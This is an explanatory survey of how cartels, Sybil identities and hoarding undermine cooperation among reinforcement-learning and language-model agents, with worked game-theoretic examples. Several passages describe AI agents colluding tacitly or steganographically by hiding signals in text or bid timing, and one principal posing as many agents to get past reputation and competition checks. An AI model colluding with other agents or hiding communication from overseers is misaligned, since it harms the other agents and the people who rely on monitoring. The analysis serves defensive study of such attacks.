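# Cartels, Sybil identities and resource hoarding as attacks on cooperation among learning agents

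## Cooperation among learning agents and three ways to attack it

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour with experience. Some learning agents use reinforcement learning, trying actions and learning to repeat the ones that earn reward. Others are language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses the actions after reading a record of what has happened so far. When several agents share a resource, such as a simulated fishery or a company's budget for paid software calls, each gains by taking more, but all of them end up worse off if everybody does. Groups can avoid this outcome through norms, reputation and restraint. Three attacks undermine this cooperation: some agents collude against the rest (a cartel), one party poses as many (Sybil identities), or an agent takes and keeps more than it uses (hoarding).

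### How the agents learn and what they face

Reinforcement learning needs no picture of the other players. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave their agents a standard method, Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

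Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward from that step, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent there, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random. It treats other agents only as part of its surroundings. Leibo and colleagues explicitly assumed that no agent reasons about what another is learning, and called this assumption independence. They adopted it to keep the computation tractable, though planning methods could in principle do without it.

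*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a language-model agent as a model inside a loop that plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Its instructions can state a rule, and it can read about a neighbour's misconduct in its own history, so it may adjust within a few rounds, whereas Leibo and colleagues trained their Q-learners for 40 million steps.

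Both kinds of agent can face a social dilemma. In the classic definition, from *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), each individual does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. One of Dawes's examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon. A single car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident is better off driving than cycling through other people's exhaust, but if everyone drives, the whole town is worse off than if everyone had cycled.

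With two players, each receives one of four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, if 2R exceeds T + S (so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other), and if the players have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or both.

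| Game | R | T | P | S | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | fear |

Dawes's definition is stricter because it requires both motives at once, and only the Prisoner's Dilemma among these games meets it. The looser definition is useful because fear alone can end cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, no agent gains by exploiting a partner, but an agent defects if it expects its partner to defect. An attacker who gives honest agents good reason to expect exploitation can therefore end cooperation even among agents that had nothing to gain by cheating.

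In games that run over many steps, Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of a policy (an agent's whole rule for choosing actions) rather than of a single action. In one of their games, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. Because a single shot reveals little about a policy, they measured how often an agent fired and set two thresholds, counting policies between them as neither cooperative nor defecting. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) extends the definition to any number of players. Attacks should also be identified from repeated behavior, since one large catch is not enough to show that an agent is hoarding, or one matching vote that two agents have formed a cartel.

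### Common pools and norms

A common-pool resource, or commons, is a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that shrinks with each unit an agent takes. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2010) sorts goods by how hard it is to keep people out and how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Food is easy to keep from others, and eating it leaves less for them. A theatre can also turn people away, but one spectator barely reduces what the others can enjoy. National defence is hard to withhold from anyone, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for the rest. Lakes, forests, fisheries and groundwater are commons because they are hard to fence off and are depleted by use. Reid and colleagues add a digital case, in which a team of agents shares a fixed daily credit for an outside software service. No agent has an incentive to save credit, so the team runs out early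 and every task stalls, including the tasks of agents that used little.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) test language-model agents in GovSim, which includes a fishery that holds at most 100 units. Five agents harvest once a month, and whatever they leave doubles, up to 100. The sustainability threshold is the largest harvest that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. With a stock of h and a harvest of x, the condition is 2(h − x) ≥ h, so the threshold is half the stock. Starting from a full pool, the five agents can each take 10 units a month indefinitely. Over-harvesting means taking more than regrowth can replace, which from a full pool is any total above 50.

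Each agent has a reason to take an eleventh unit. It gains 1, but that unit would have doubled, so the pool is 2 short next month. If the five agents make up the shortfall by equal cuts, each gives up 0.4. The agent that took the extra unit is therefore 0.6 better off than if it had not, however many of the others also took one. But if all five do it, each gains 1 and gives up 2, so both halves of Dawes's definition hold. A sole owner would leave the unit in the pool, because it would bear the whole loss of 2 for a gain of 1. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) gives the general condition from economic theory that agents keep taking as long as each one's share of the added loss to the group is smaller than its own gain from one more unit.

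A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow and may enforce. In the pool, the norm is ten units each. Groups usually enforce norms with sanctions, which are penalties such as fines or removal. Sanctions can turn a dilemma into a situation where cooperating benefits each member, but Dawes points out that policing uses up resources, sometimes more than the cooperation is worth.

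In the laboratory experiments that Ostrom reviews, isolated and anonymous participants over-harvested a shared resource. When they were allowed to talk, they over-harvested less and earned more together, although standard game theory predicts that talk alone will change nothing. Dawes attributes such restraint to altruism, conscience and social norms, which can matter more to people than the payoff. He also thinks people need some reason to believe that others will not defect. None of this necessarily carries over to learning agents. A Q-learner learns only from its reward, while a language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness.

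### Three supports and the attacks on them

Quotas, votes, reputations and fines work only if certain things are true of the participants.

One of them is that agents act independently. When five agents vote on a quota or report on one another's conduct, a majority is informative because each agent has reached its own position. A cartel is a subset of agents that coordinate to gain at the expense of those outside it, so its members' votes and reports are no longer independent. Members need not communicate to coordinate. Reid and colleagues distinguish explicit collusion, where agents openly discuss a common strategy, from tacit collusion, where they converge by observing one another's actions, and from steganographic collusion, where they hide signals in ordinary-looking text or in the size and timing of bids. Q-learners that are independent in the technical sense may therefore not be independent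 in the sense a vote requires, because agents that never reason about one another can still settle into a pattern that benefits them jointly.

Most arrangements also assume that each identity is one party. A principal is the person, firm or agent behind one or more identities. A Sybil identity (the term comes from network security) is one of several that a single principal runs and passes off as independent. When a group counts identities, whether to divide a harvest or to average ratings, Sybil identities distort the count. They also weaken the group's memory of past behaviour. Reid and colleagues note that a reputation system depends on persistent identity, because an agent can otherwise drop a name with a bad record and return under a clean one, which is called whitewashing.

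Finally, agents must use what they take or give it back. An agent that can only consume a resource harvests no more than it can use, but storage removes that limit. Hoarding means acquiring and keeping more of a resource than one uses, so that others go without. It often occurs alongside over-harvesting and is easily confused with it. Over-harvesting occurs when the group's total harvest exceeds regrowth, regardless of what each agent does with its take.

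Over-harvesting and hoarding can each happen without the other. If the five agents each take 15 units and consume them all, 25 remain and the pool regrows to only 50, even though nobody has hoarded anything. If one agent takes 30, consumes 10 and stores 20 while the others get 5 each, the total is 50 and the pool refills completely, but the other four still go short while the stored units sit unused. A cap on the total harvest would prevent the over-harvesting but not the hoarding.

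### The five-agent pool under attack

In a cartel attack, three of the five agents form a majority and vote themselves 15 units each, leaving 2.5 for each of the other two. The harvest is still 50 and the pool still refills to 100, so an observer who tracked only the stock would report a well-run commons. But the norm of equal shares is gone. Perolat and colleagues measure equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality, so a score of 1 means that every agent collects the same amount. The cartel lowers this score from 1 to 0.7. The stock may also suffer later. If the two outsiders disregard the vote and keep taking their customary 10 units each, the harvest rises to 65 and the pool regrows only to 70.

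Now suppose the group keeps equal shares but one agent registers four extra identities. The 50 units are split among nine names, so each gets 5.56. The attacker collects five of those shares, or 27.8 units, while each honest agent gets 5.56 instead of its previous 10. The stock is again safe, but this time even the equality score can mislead. The score is a perfect 1 across the nine identities, and only someone who knew which names belonged together could calculate that it is 0.64 across the five principals. With k identities against four honest agents, the attacker collects 50k/(k + 4) units, so twenty identities would bring it 41.7. If registration is free, the attacker always gains by adding more identities.

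Severe hoarding directly depletes the stock. Suppose one agent takes 40 units, uses 10 and stores 30, while the other four take their usual 10 each. Twenty units remain, the pool regrows to 40, and the sustainable harvest falls from 50 units to 20, or 4 per agent. If the four honest agents follow the old norm the next month and take 10 each, they empty the pool themselves, while the hoarder can live on its store for three months. To restore the full stock, all five would have to take nothing for two months while the pool regrows from 40 to 80 and then to 100. A norm that fixes each agent's share of the stock would work better than one that fixes a number of units, though it would not recover the 30 units in storage.

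The attacks can also be combined. The agent with five names out of nine holds a majority, so it can pass the cartel's motion without partners. It then gets 45 of the 50 units, 9 for each of its identities, and each honest agent gets 1.25. Reid and colleagues list this as a separate risk, in which a single party presents a coordinated strategy as the choices of many independent agents to get past competition rules and reputation checks. From outside, five Sybil identities look much like a cartel of five agents, but the remedies differ. A good enough offer may tempt a member of a real cartel to defect, because its interests are separate from those of the other members, but this can't work on Sybil identities that share one principal.

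A cartel can also hoard. If each of the three members takes 15 units a month, uses 10 and stores 5, the cartel holds 105 units after seven months, more than the pool can hold, without any member over-harvesting. A large store may give the cartel a further advantage. Reid and colleagues describe a possible loop in which more capable agents earn more, spend the money on computing power and become even more capable, although in their account only the link from capability to better bargains has experimental support.

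There are four kinds of evidence on these attacks, and none can replace the others. Game theory can prove that an attack must benefit the attacker, or that it cannot, for agents and rules that fit the assumptions. Simulations with fixed strategies measure how much harm a known attack does, but not whether an agent would discover it on its own. Experiments with learning agents can test that, but in environments not much more complex than the five-agent pool; Perolat and colleagues call their own model reductionist. Deployed systems have real stakes and real attackers, but investigators often cannot tell who controls an identity or what would have happened without the attack.

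## Theory: when a cartel holds together

A cartel faces the same problem as the group it attacks. Its members do best together if each holds back, but each one gains by holding back less than it promised. Economists worked out most of the theory for firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Much of it carries over to agents that share a pool of resources, because both kinds of group have to sustain restraint.

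### Two firms and the discount factor

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of P = 12 − Q, where Q is their combined output. If they compete, each chooses the output that earns it the most given the other's output (Cournot competition). The best reply to a rival's output of q is (12 − q)/2, so both firms are making their best reply when each produces 4 units. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. If they collude, they act as a single seller and produce 6 units between them. The price rises to 6 and each earns 18.

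Colluding is a Prisoner's Dilemma for the firms. If each can make either 3 or 4 units, then R = 18, T = 20, P = 16 and S = 15 in the notation used for two-player games above. A firm free to choose any output can earn slightly more than T, because its best reply to a partner that makes 3 units is to make 4.5, for a profit of 20.25.

In a single round, then, the cartel fails. If the firms meet repeatedly, each can promise to make 3 units for as long as the other does, and to compete forever after a breach. Let C be a firm's profit per round from colluding, D its profit in the round when it deviates, and N its profit per round with no cartel. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round, which plays the same part as γ in Q-learning. A firm that keeps its promise earns C in every round, worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that deviates earns D once and N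 from then on, worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus C − N, the profit the cheater gives up in each later round. Here the gain is 2.25 and the loss is 2 per round, so the cartel can last if δ is at least 2.25/4.25, or about 0.53.

δ depends on both the firms' patience and the probability that they meet again, and it falls in proportion to that probability. A known last round is worse for the cartel, because nobody can punish a breach in that round, so both firms deviate in it. Since they will deviate in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* gives this result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection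 is the only equilibrium if the number of rounds is known.

A cartel is harder to hold together with more members, because each member's share of the joint profit shrinks faster than what it can earn by cheating. With the same demand, the minimum δ is 0.57 for three firms, 0.64 for five and 0.75 for ten. A high enough δ makes a cartel possible but doesn't guarantee one. Competing in every round is still an equilibrium, since no firm gains by being the only one to hold back.

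### Who joins and who stays out

With three or more firms, some can collude while others stay out. If three firms compete, each makes 3 units and earns 9. If two of them form a cartel, they act as one firm facing one rival, so the cartel and the rival each make 4 units and earn 16. Split equally, the cartel's 16 gives each member 8, less than the 9 each earned by competing.

| Firms in the cartel | Profit per member | Profit per outsider |
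|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 |
| Two | 8 | 16 |
| Three | 12 | – |

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, split stability into two conditions. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. The two-firm cartel is externally stable, because the outsider would drop from 16 to 12 if it joined. But it isn't internally stable, since a member that leaves goes from 8 to 9. The full cartel fails the internal test by more: a member earns 12, and would earn 16 outside if the other two stayed together.

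Two firms can lose by coordinating, even though they could still produce what they did before. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, the working paper behind their 1983 article *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, explain this by separating the pair's gain from cutting output from its loss when the outsider responds. If the outsider kept making 3 units, the pair would cut its output from 6 to 4.5 and raise its joint profit from 18 to 20.25. But the outsider expands to 4 units when the pair cuts back, which lowers the pair's profit to 16. The pair can't credibly commit to its old 6 units, because once the outsider had settled on 3, the pair would always earn more by cutting back.

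For identical firms with constant costs and linear demand, Salant and colleagues found that any merger of fewer than 80 percent of the firms reduces the merging firms' joint profit. With five firms and the demand curve used here, a merger of two reduces it by 2.24, a merger of three reduces it by 3, a merger of four leaves it unchanged, and only a merger of all five raises it. A cartel in such a market can therefore leave its members worse off than no cartel would, and most of the benefit goes to firms that refused to join.

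The result depends on the cartel being unable to commit to an output before the outsider chooses. If it could, the pair would make 6 units, the outsider would produce 3, and no firm would lose. In the model of d'Aspremont and colleagues, the cartel moves first by setting a price, and the outsiders take that price as given and produce as much as they profitably can. Outsiders still earn more than members, but with a finite number of firms some stable cartel always exists. The proof starts with a cartel of one and lets outsiders join one at a time until none wants to. At each step the newest member joined because it was better off inside, so it has no reason to leave.

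Such a cartel has less effect on the price when the market has more firms. In an example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, three is the only stable cartel size whenever there are at least four firms. Their demand and cost functions imply that a cartel of three raises the price from 0.50 to 0.58 in a market of four firms but barely changes it in a market of a hundred. If each firm is infinitesimally small, no cartel is stable, because a member can leave without affecting the price and so loses nothing by leaving.

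These stability tests account for only one move. In the three-firm market, a firm that leaves the full cartel expects to earn 16 because it assumes that the other two will keep colluding. But they would then earn 8 each, and could earn 9 each by giving up the cartel. If they did, the leaver would also earn 9, less than the 12 it earned in the cartel. So the full cartel is unstable if the remaining members would keep colluding, but may be stable if they would not, provided δ is at least the 0.57 given above.

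### When members cannot see one another cheat

The discount-factor condition assumes that a breach is visible and that punishment follows in the next round. Stigler (1964) thought that real cartels struggle to detect breaches, and treated policing an agreement as a problem of information. A firm that secretly cuts its price wins customers from its partners, who see only that their own sales have fallen, which could equally be bad luck. Carlton and Peltzman, in their *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), compare the partners' position to a dice game that a player expects to lose 15 times in 50. Losing 20 times in 50 is only 1.5 standard deviations above the expected number and proves little. Losing 400 times in 1,000 is the same rate, but it is almost 7 standard deviations above the expected number, so the player should conclude that the die is loaded.

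Cheating is also harder to detect in a large cartel, because the losses are spread over more members. If a cheater wins ten customers, a single partner would lose all ten, but five partners sharing the loss equally would lose only two each, which is much harder to tell from chance.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel that polices itself when demand is uncertain. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that firms in Stigler's theory hide their prices, whereas Green and Porter's firms hide their output and all observe the market price. Agents that can see how many fish are left, but not who caught the rest, are in the same position as Green and Porter's firms.

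In the second model, the firms collude as long as the price stays above a trigger. If it falls below, they compete for a set number of rounds and then go back to colluding. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but still have to compete after a low price, because otherwise a firm could cheat without being punished.

The two-firm example shows how much noise a cartel can bear. Suppose that the alarm goes off with probability f when both firms comply and with a higher probability g when one deviates, and that an alarm ends the cartel for good. Let V be the total value of complying. Deviating brings an extra D − C now and raises the chance of losing the cartel by g − f, so complying is at least as good if

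D − C ≤ δ (g − f) [V − N/(1 − δ)], where V − N/(1 − δ) = (C − N) / (1 − δ + δf)

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + g(C − N) − f(D − N)]

With perfect monitoring (g = 1, f = 0), this reduces to the earlier condition. If the alarm detects 60 percent of deviations and goes off falsely in 10 percent of honest rounds, the minimum δ rises from 0.53 to 0.74. If it detects 40 percent and goes off falsely in 20 percent, no amount of patience can sustain the cartel. Even a viable cartel whose members never deviate ends after ten rounds on average if the false alarm rate is 10 percent. Temporary price wars avoid this but deter deviation less.

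A cartel can also adapt by restricting output less. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, showed that under uncertain demand the best output for a cartel is generally above the one that maximises joint profit in a single round. This output never falls as the number of firms or the variance of demand increases, and it approaches the competitive level as the number of firms grows. Suppose the two firms agree on 3.5 units each instead of 3. Each earns 17.5 instead of 18, but the gain from cheating drops from 2.25 to 0.56. With the alarm that was too unreliable to sustain the original cartel, this milder cartel survives if δ is at least 0.75, although so small a deviation might also be harder to detect. Noise therefore tends to leave cartels that do less harm and are harder for an investigator to tell from ordinary competition.

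### Alliances in a social dilemma

Firms in a cartel gain by cutting output, while a group in a social dilemma can gain by controlling how its own cooperation depends on everyone else's. The standard example of a social dilemma is the public goods game, in which each of n players can contribute c to a pot. The game multiplies the pot by r, which lies between 1 and n, and divides it equally among the players, including those who gave nothing. With five players, c = 1 and r = 2, everyone earns 1 if all contribute and 0 if nobody does, but each contribution returns only 0.4 to the player who made it.

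Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, studied alliances whose members all follow one simple rule in a repeated game. Each ally contributes with a probability that depends only on its own last move and on how many others contributed in that round. For suitable probabilities, the long-run average payoffs satisfy

average payoff of outsiders = s × (average payoff of allies) + (1 − s) × l

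The allies choose the slope s and the baseline l within certain limits. The equation then holds whatever the outsiders do, even if they form their own alliance. With s = 1, outsiders and allies earn the same on average. With s = 0, the allies fix the outsiders' average payoff at l.

In the five-player game, three allies can hold the outsiders' average net payoff to zero. Let j be the number of other players who contributed in the last round. An ally that contributed in that round does so again with probability 0.3 + 0.05j, and an ally that did not contributes with probability 0.05j. If the two outsiders contribute in every round, each ally contributes in one round out of six on average. The pot then averages 2.5, the game doubles it to 5, and each player receives 1. Each outsider contributes 1 per round and so nets nothing, while each ally nets 0.83. If the outsiders never contribute, the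 allies eventually stop as well, and everyone gets zero.

The alliance can set the outsiders' average payoff anywhere from zero to the full-cooperation payoff only if it makes up at least (r − 1)/r of the group. In a group of five, that means at least three players when r = 2 and four when r = 3. With r = 2, two allies could fix the outsiders' average only at values between 0.27 and 0.73, and a single player could not fix it at all.

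Holding outsiders to zero hurts the allies, though, because it gives outsiders no reason to contribute. An extortionate alliance keeps the baseline at the payoff for mutual defection but sets s between 0 and 1, so outsiders get a fixed fraction of what the allies earn above that baseline. Outsiders then do best as a group by contributing every time, although most of the benefit goes to the allies.

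The evidence on whether victims give in to extortion comes from two-player games between people and computer programs. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated twice as often with generous programs as with extortionate ones, even though full cooperation would have earned them the most against both. The generous programs therefore earned more than the extortionate ones. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result for long games in which people knew they faced a computer. After learning, people cooperated about equally with both kinds of program, and the extortionate one earned more. A victim that responds only to its own payoff, as a Q-learner does, may be easier to extort than a person who resents unfairness.

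The theory has other limits. It does not explain how an alliance would form. An extortionate alliance also has trouble recruiting, because if everyone adopted its rule, everyone would earn the mutual-defection payoff. Control weakens when players misperceive one another's moves, according to work reviewed in *Mitigation of block withholding attack based on zero-determinant strategy*. The structure of some games also limits how far an alliance can lower outsiders' payoffs. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to pay a cost c so that everyone receives a benefit b. Any outsider can volunteer and be sure of b − c, so even a large alliance can't push an outsider's payoff below that.

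### Cartels without an agreement

The cartels described so far were deliberate. Peixoto and Bornholdt (2012), in *No need for conspiracy*, simulated a market in which high prices arise among sellers that neither communicate nor punish anyone. Each of the market's million agents is both a buyer and a seller. A seller offers some value for money w between 0 and 1 and earns 1 − w from each customer. Buyers can change sellers but must always buy from exactly K of them, like drivers who need petrol.

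At each step the simulation picks one agent at random. With probability a, the agent revises its offer by looking at another random seller and copying that seller's w if that seller earns at least as much. Otherwise the agent acts as a buyer, comparing one of its current sellers with a random alternative and switching if the alternative offers at least as good value. A random agent also has a tiny chance of receiving a random new value of w.

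When a is small, buyers leave sellers with poor offers before other sellers can copy them, and w climbs towards 1. Above a critical value of a, low offers spread faster than buyers can react. Buyers soon have few good offers to switch to, and all sellers benefit from the lack of choice. Average value for money then stays below 1 but swings widely and unpredictably. The remaining good sellers gradually attract so many customers that they earn more than the rest. Others then copy them, and w rises until low offers spread again.

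The critical value falls sharply as K, the number of sellers per buyer, increases. It is about 0.56 with one seller, 0.08 with five and 0.03 with ten. A buyer reviews only one relationship at a time, so the more sellers it has, the longer it keeps buying from a bad one.

Peixoto and Bornholdt offer the model as a qualitative explanation of fluctuating petrol prices and did not fit it to price data. Their sellers copy successful strategies without anticipating anyone's reaction, whereas pricing algorithms can learn to punish rivals. Still, the model shows that an outcome resembling a cartel's is weak evidence of an agreement. Because these sellers have no agreement to break up or informers to reward, the most direct remedy is to let buyers compare sellers and switch faster.

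### The defender's problem

Where a cartel depends on repetition, monitoring and punishment, a defender might try to remove them, but good norms depend on them too. In the five-player public goods game, a player earns 1 per round if everyone contributes, 1.6 in the round when it alone stops, and nothing after cooperation breaks down. The earlier condition for cartels applies equally to the norm of contributing, which can last if δ is at least 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38.

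Whether the cartel or the norm fails first depends on the payoffs. With r = 2, if agents meet so briefly that δ falls to 0.45, the norm can survive but the two-firm cartel cannot. With r = 1.25, the norm needs a δ of 0.75, so shortening relationships would destroy it long before the cartel. Hiding agents' records can also harm both. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* notes that cooperation is already hard to sustain in large groups whose members make mistakes, so a defender who adds noise may be hurting the norm where it is weakest.

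Measures that act on only one of the two conditions look more promising. A reward of 5 for a member that breaks a cartel raises D in the two-firm example from 20.25 to 25.25 and the minimum δ from 0.53 to 0.78, without affecting the norm. A defender could also give records of individual conduct to a trusted enforcer but not to the agents. The enforcer could still sanction breaches of the norm, while cartel members would have to guess at one another's conduct, as Stigler described. This only works if the enforcer is honest and the members have no private way to prove to one another what they did.

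A defender should also leave some coalitions alone. When two of the three firms in the earlier market collude, the outsider's profit rises from 9 to 16, but buyers pay 4 instead of 3. A shared fishery has no equivalent of those buyers. In the earlier over-harvesting example, five agents that each try to take 15 units a month halve the 100-unit pool in the first month and empty it in the second, ending with 25 units each. If three of them agree to take only 6 while the other two still take 15, the total is 48 and the pool refills every month. The outsiders gain most, but by the fifth month each member is also ahead, with 30 units rather than 25.

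A member that then leaves and takes 15 pushes the harvest to 57, and the pool is practically empty after three months. The leaver gets about 45 units, but it would have passed that total in the eighth month if it had stayed, so a patient member stays. Its restraint matters because the coalition is only just large enough, much as in the small markets of d'Aspremont and colleagues. Generous alliances in the public goods game similarly accept more than their share of any shortfall from full cooperation. In seven-player simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, large enough generous alliances earned more for their own members than fair or extortionate ones did, because they avoided cycles of retaliation. However, their opponents played fixed random strategies and could not learn to exploit the generosity. Colluders in a scrip system, where agents pay for services in an artificial currency, may also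 leave others better off.

These coalitions differ from a cartel in how they treat outsiders, and that can change even if their members stay the same. If the group sets quotas by vote, the three agents that restrain themselves can become the three-agent cartel described earlier.

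## Theory: what fake identities can and cannot gain

Unlike a cartel, a principal that runs several identities has no partners to recruit or police. Its attack fails only if the group can tell that the identities belong together, or if extra identities bring no benefit.

### Why names are hard to count

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), considers computers that know one another only through messages. Each honest computer presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present several. He assumes unrealistically favorable conditions, in which every message arrives and cryptography stops anyone from stealing another's identity. But a cryptographic key proves only that today's sender is the same as yesterday's, not that two keys have different owners.

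Without a trusted authority, two identities can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one computer couldn't do alone. A test might require each identity to reply within a short time, store a large block of random data, or solve a computational puzzle. Douceur proves that such tests achieve little.

The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to pass, so an attacker with 50 times that computer's resources can pass it 50 times. The group also has to test everyone at once, because if it tests names one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computing power for each and register as many names as it likes. A storage test is a partial exception, because the group can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data. But honest members then have to give up most of their storage for as long as the checks continue.

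Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three accepted names can vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the weakest computer gains if honest members run their tests at different times. Suppose there are 100 honest members and a newcomer needs five vouchers. The attacker presents one name to the first five members, another to the next five, and so on, until it has 20 accepted names. If the group's voting procedure can tolerate a third of identities being dishonest, it can now tolerate only a sixtieth of participants, because each dishonest participant can hold 20 identities.

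Douceur concludes that, to keep out fake identities without an authority, a group needs members with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests across the whole system, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are dishonest members. He argues that no large system can meet these conditions. A handful of agents on identical hardware might meet them, but whoever runs the hardware could act as the authority instead. Some systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, systems that identify members by internet address rely on the body that allocates addresses, and they lose their protection if the allocation rules change.

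### Whitewashing and the cost of being new

Whitewashing, or replacing a name that has a bad record, takes only one name at a time. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models it in a large population where random pairs play a Prisoner's Dilemma each round. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see each name's full record, but not who is using the name.

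Let α be 0.1, so that a player stays for ten rounds on average. If names are permanent, a simple norm sustains cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone except a player that broke the norm in the last round, who must cooperate while its partner defects. Breaking the norm gains a player 1 immediately. If it is still playing in the next round, which has a probability of 0.9, it gets −1 instead of 1, so its expected loss is 1.8. If names are free, the offender can avoid this loss by returning as a newcomer, and it can earn 2 in every round for as long as others trust newcomers.

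The group can prevent this by making newcomers pay dues. Suppose that newcomers always cooperate but that a veteran defects against a newcomer with probability q. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α, so it expects 1 − 2(1 − α)q in its first round. A veteran expects 1 + αq per round, because it sometimes collects dues. Starting again therefore costs a veteran the difference between the two, which is (2 − α)q. A veteran that cheats gains 1 now and pays this cost if it survives to the next round, so honesty is at least as good when

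(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1

With α = 0.1, q has to be at least 0.585. A newcomer's expected payoff in its first round is then −0.05 instead of 1, while a veteran's is 1.06 per round. Each time a veteran collects dues, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains only 1. The average payoff across the population is 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.947 instead of 1. If α doubles to 0.2, the average falls to 0.889. Honest newcomers bear this loss, which grows with turnover.

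Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better than charging every newcomer dues if the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Charging newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would make little practical difference. In a population of 1,000 whose members each err 1 percent of the time, there are about ten errors per round, and only about one round in 23,000 has none, so newcomers would in practice always pay. Starting them on low-stakes games is less efficient than charging dues, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

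*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, uses a form of dues. New agents get the minimum voting weight, can't review others' work, and have their own contributions checked more closely. Johnson leaves a full analysis of attacks to later work. Dues should discourage an agent from abandoning a bad record, since it would have to build a new one. They are less useful against a patient principal that builds up many names at once. Friedman and Resnick's model excludes this case because it gives each player only one name at a time.

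### Reputation in a network of ratings

When agents rate one another, their ratings form a network with an arrow from each agent to every agent it trusts. A reputation score is symmetric if it depends only on the shape of this network, not on who occupies which position. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric score is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as a score that is the same for everyone.

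The attacker can copy the whole network using fake identities, with the same connections between them. Every honest agent then has a fake counterpart in an identical position, and a symmetric score must rate the two equally. The attacker therefore controls a fake identity that scores as high as the most trusted honest agent, however little anyone trusted the attacker before.

A score calculated from one observer's viewpoint can avoid this. Suppose the observer gives agent A a trust rating of 3 and agent B a rating of 2, and that A and B rate the attacker at 2 and 1. If each rating is the capacity of a pipe, the attacker's score is the maximum flow from the observer to the attacker, which here is 2 + 1 = 3. Even if the attacker creates a hundred fake identities that rate one another at a million, any flow to them must pass through the pipes from A and B, so none of them can score more than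 3.

However, if every name with a positive score has a vote, an attacker with a hundred names that each score 3 gets a hundred votes. To limit the attacker to three votes, the group has to calculate the flow to all voters at once and use up one unit for each vote. Flow-based scores also create problems for honest agents, because different observers give the same agent different scores and a newcomer whom nobody has rated scores zero. Starting from a few pre-trusted members, as the EigenTrust system does, gives the group a common score, but somebody has to choose those members.

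Keeping a record of work done and received is harder still, because a principal can earn credit under one name and spend it under a series of fake ones. Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that mechanisms meeting three requirements could not prevent strongly beneficial attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* shows that this result no longer holds under a more rigorous definition of what the attacker gains. Whether a mechanism counts as Sybil-proof therefore depends partly on how much gain the definition allows.

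### Auctions and weighted votes

A group could sell shares of a resource instead of allotting them by reputation. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction gives the items to the bidders who together value them most, and charges each winner the loss its presence causes the other bidders. If every bidder has only one identity, no bidder can do better than bidding its true value.

Suppose two items are for sale and a rival bids 10 for the pair, with no interest in either item alone. An attacker values the pair at 8. Under one name, it would lose by bidding truthfully and would have to pay 10 to win. Instead, it enters two names, each bidding 9 for a different item, and they win with a total of 18. Without one of these names, the highest total the remaining bids could reach would be 10. With it, the remaining bidders get only the 9 bid by the attacker's other name. Each name pays the difference,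 which is 1. The attacker gets the pair for 2 and gains 6, the rival gets nothing, and the seller receives 2 instead of the 8 that the rival would have paid.

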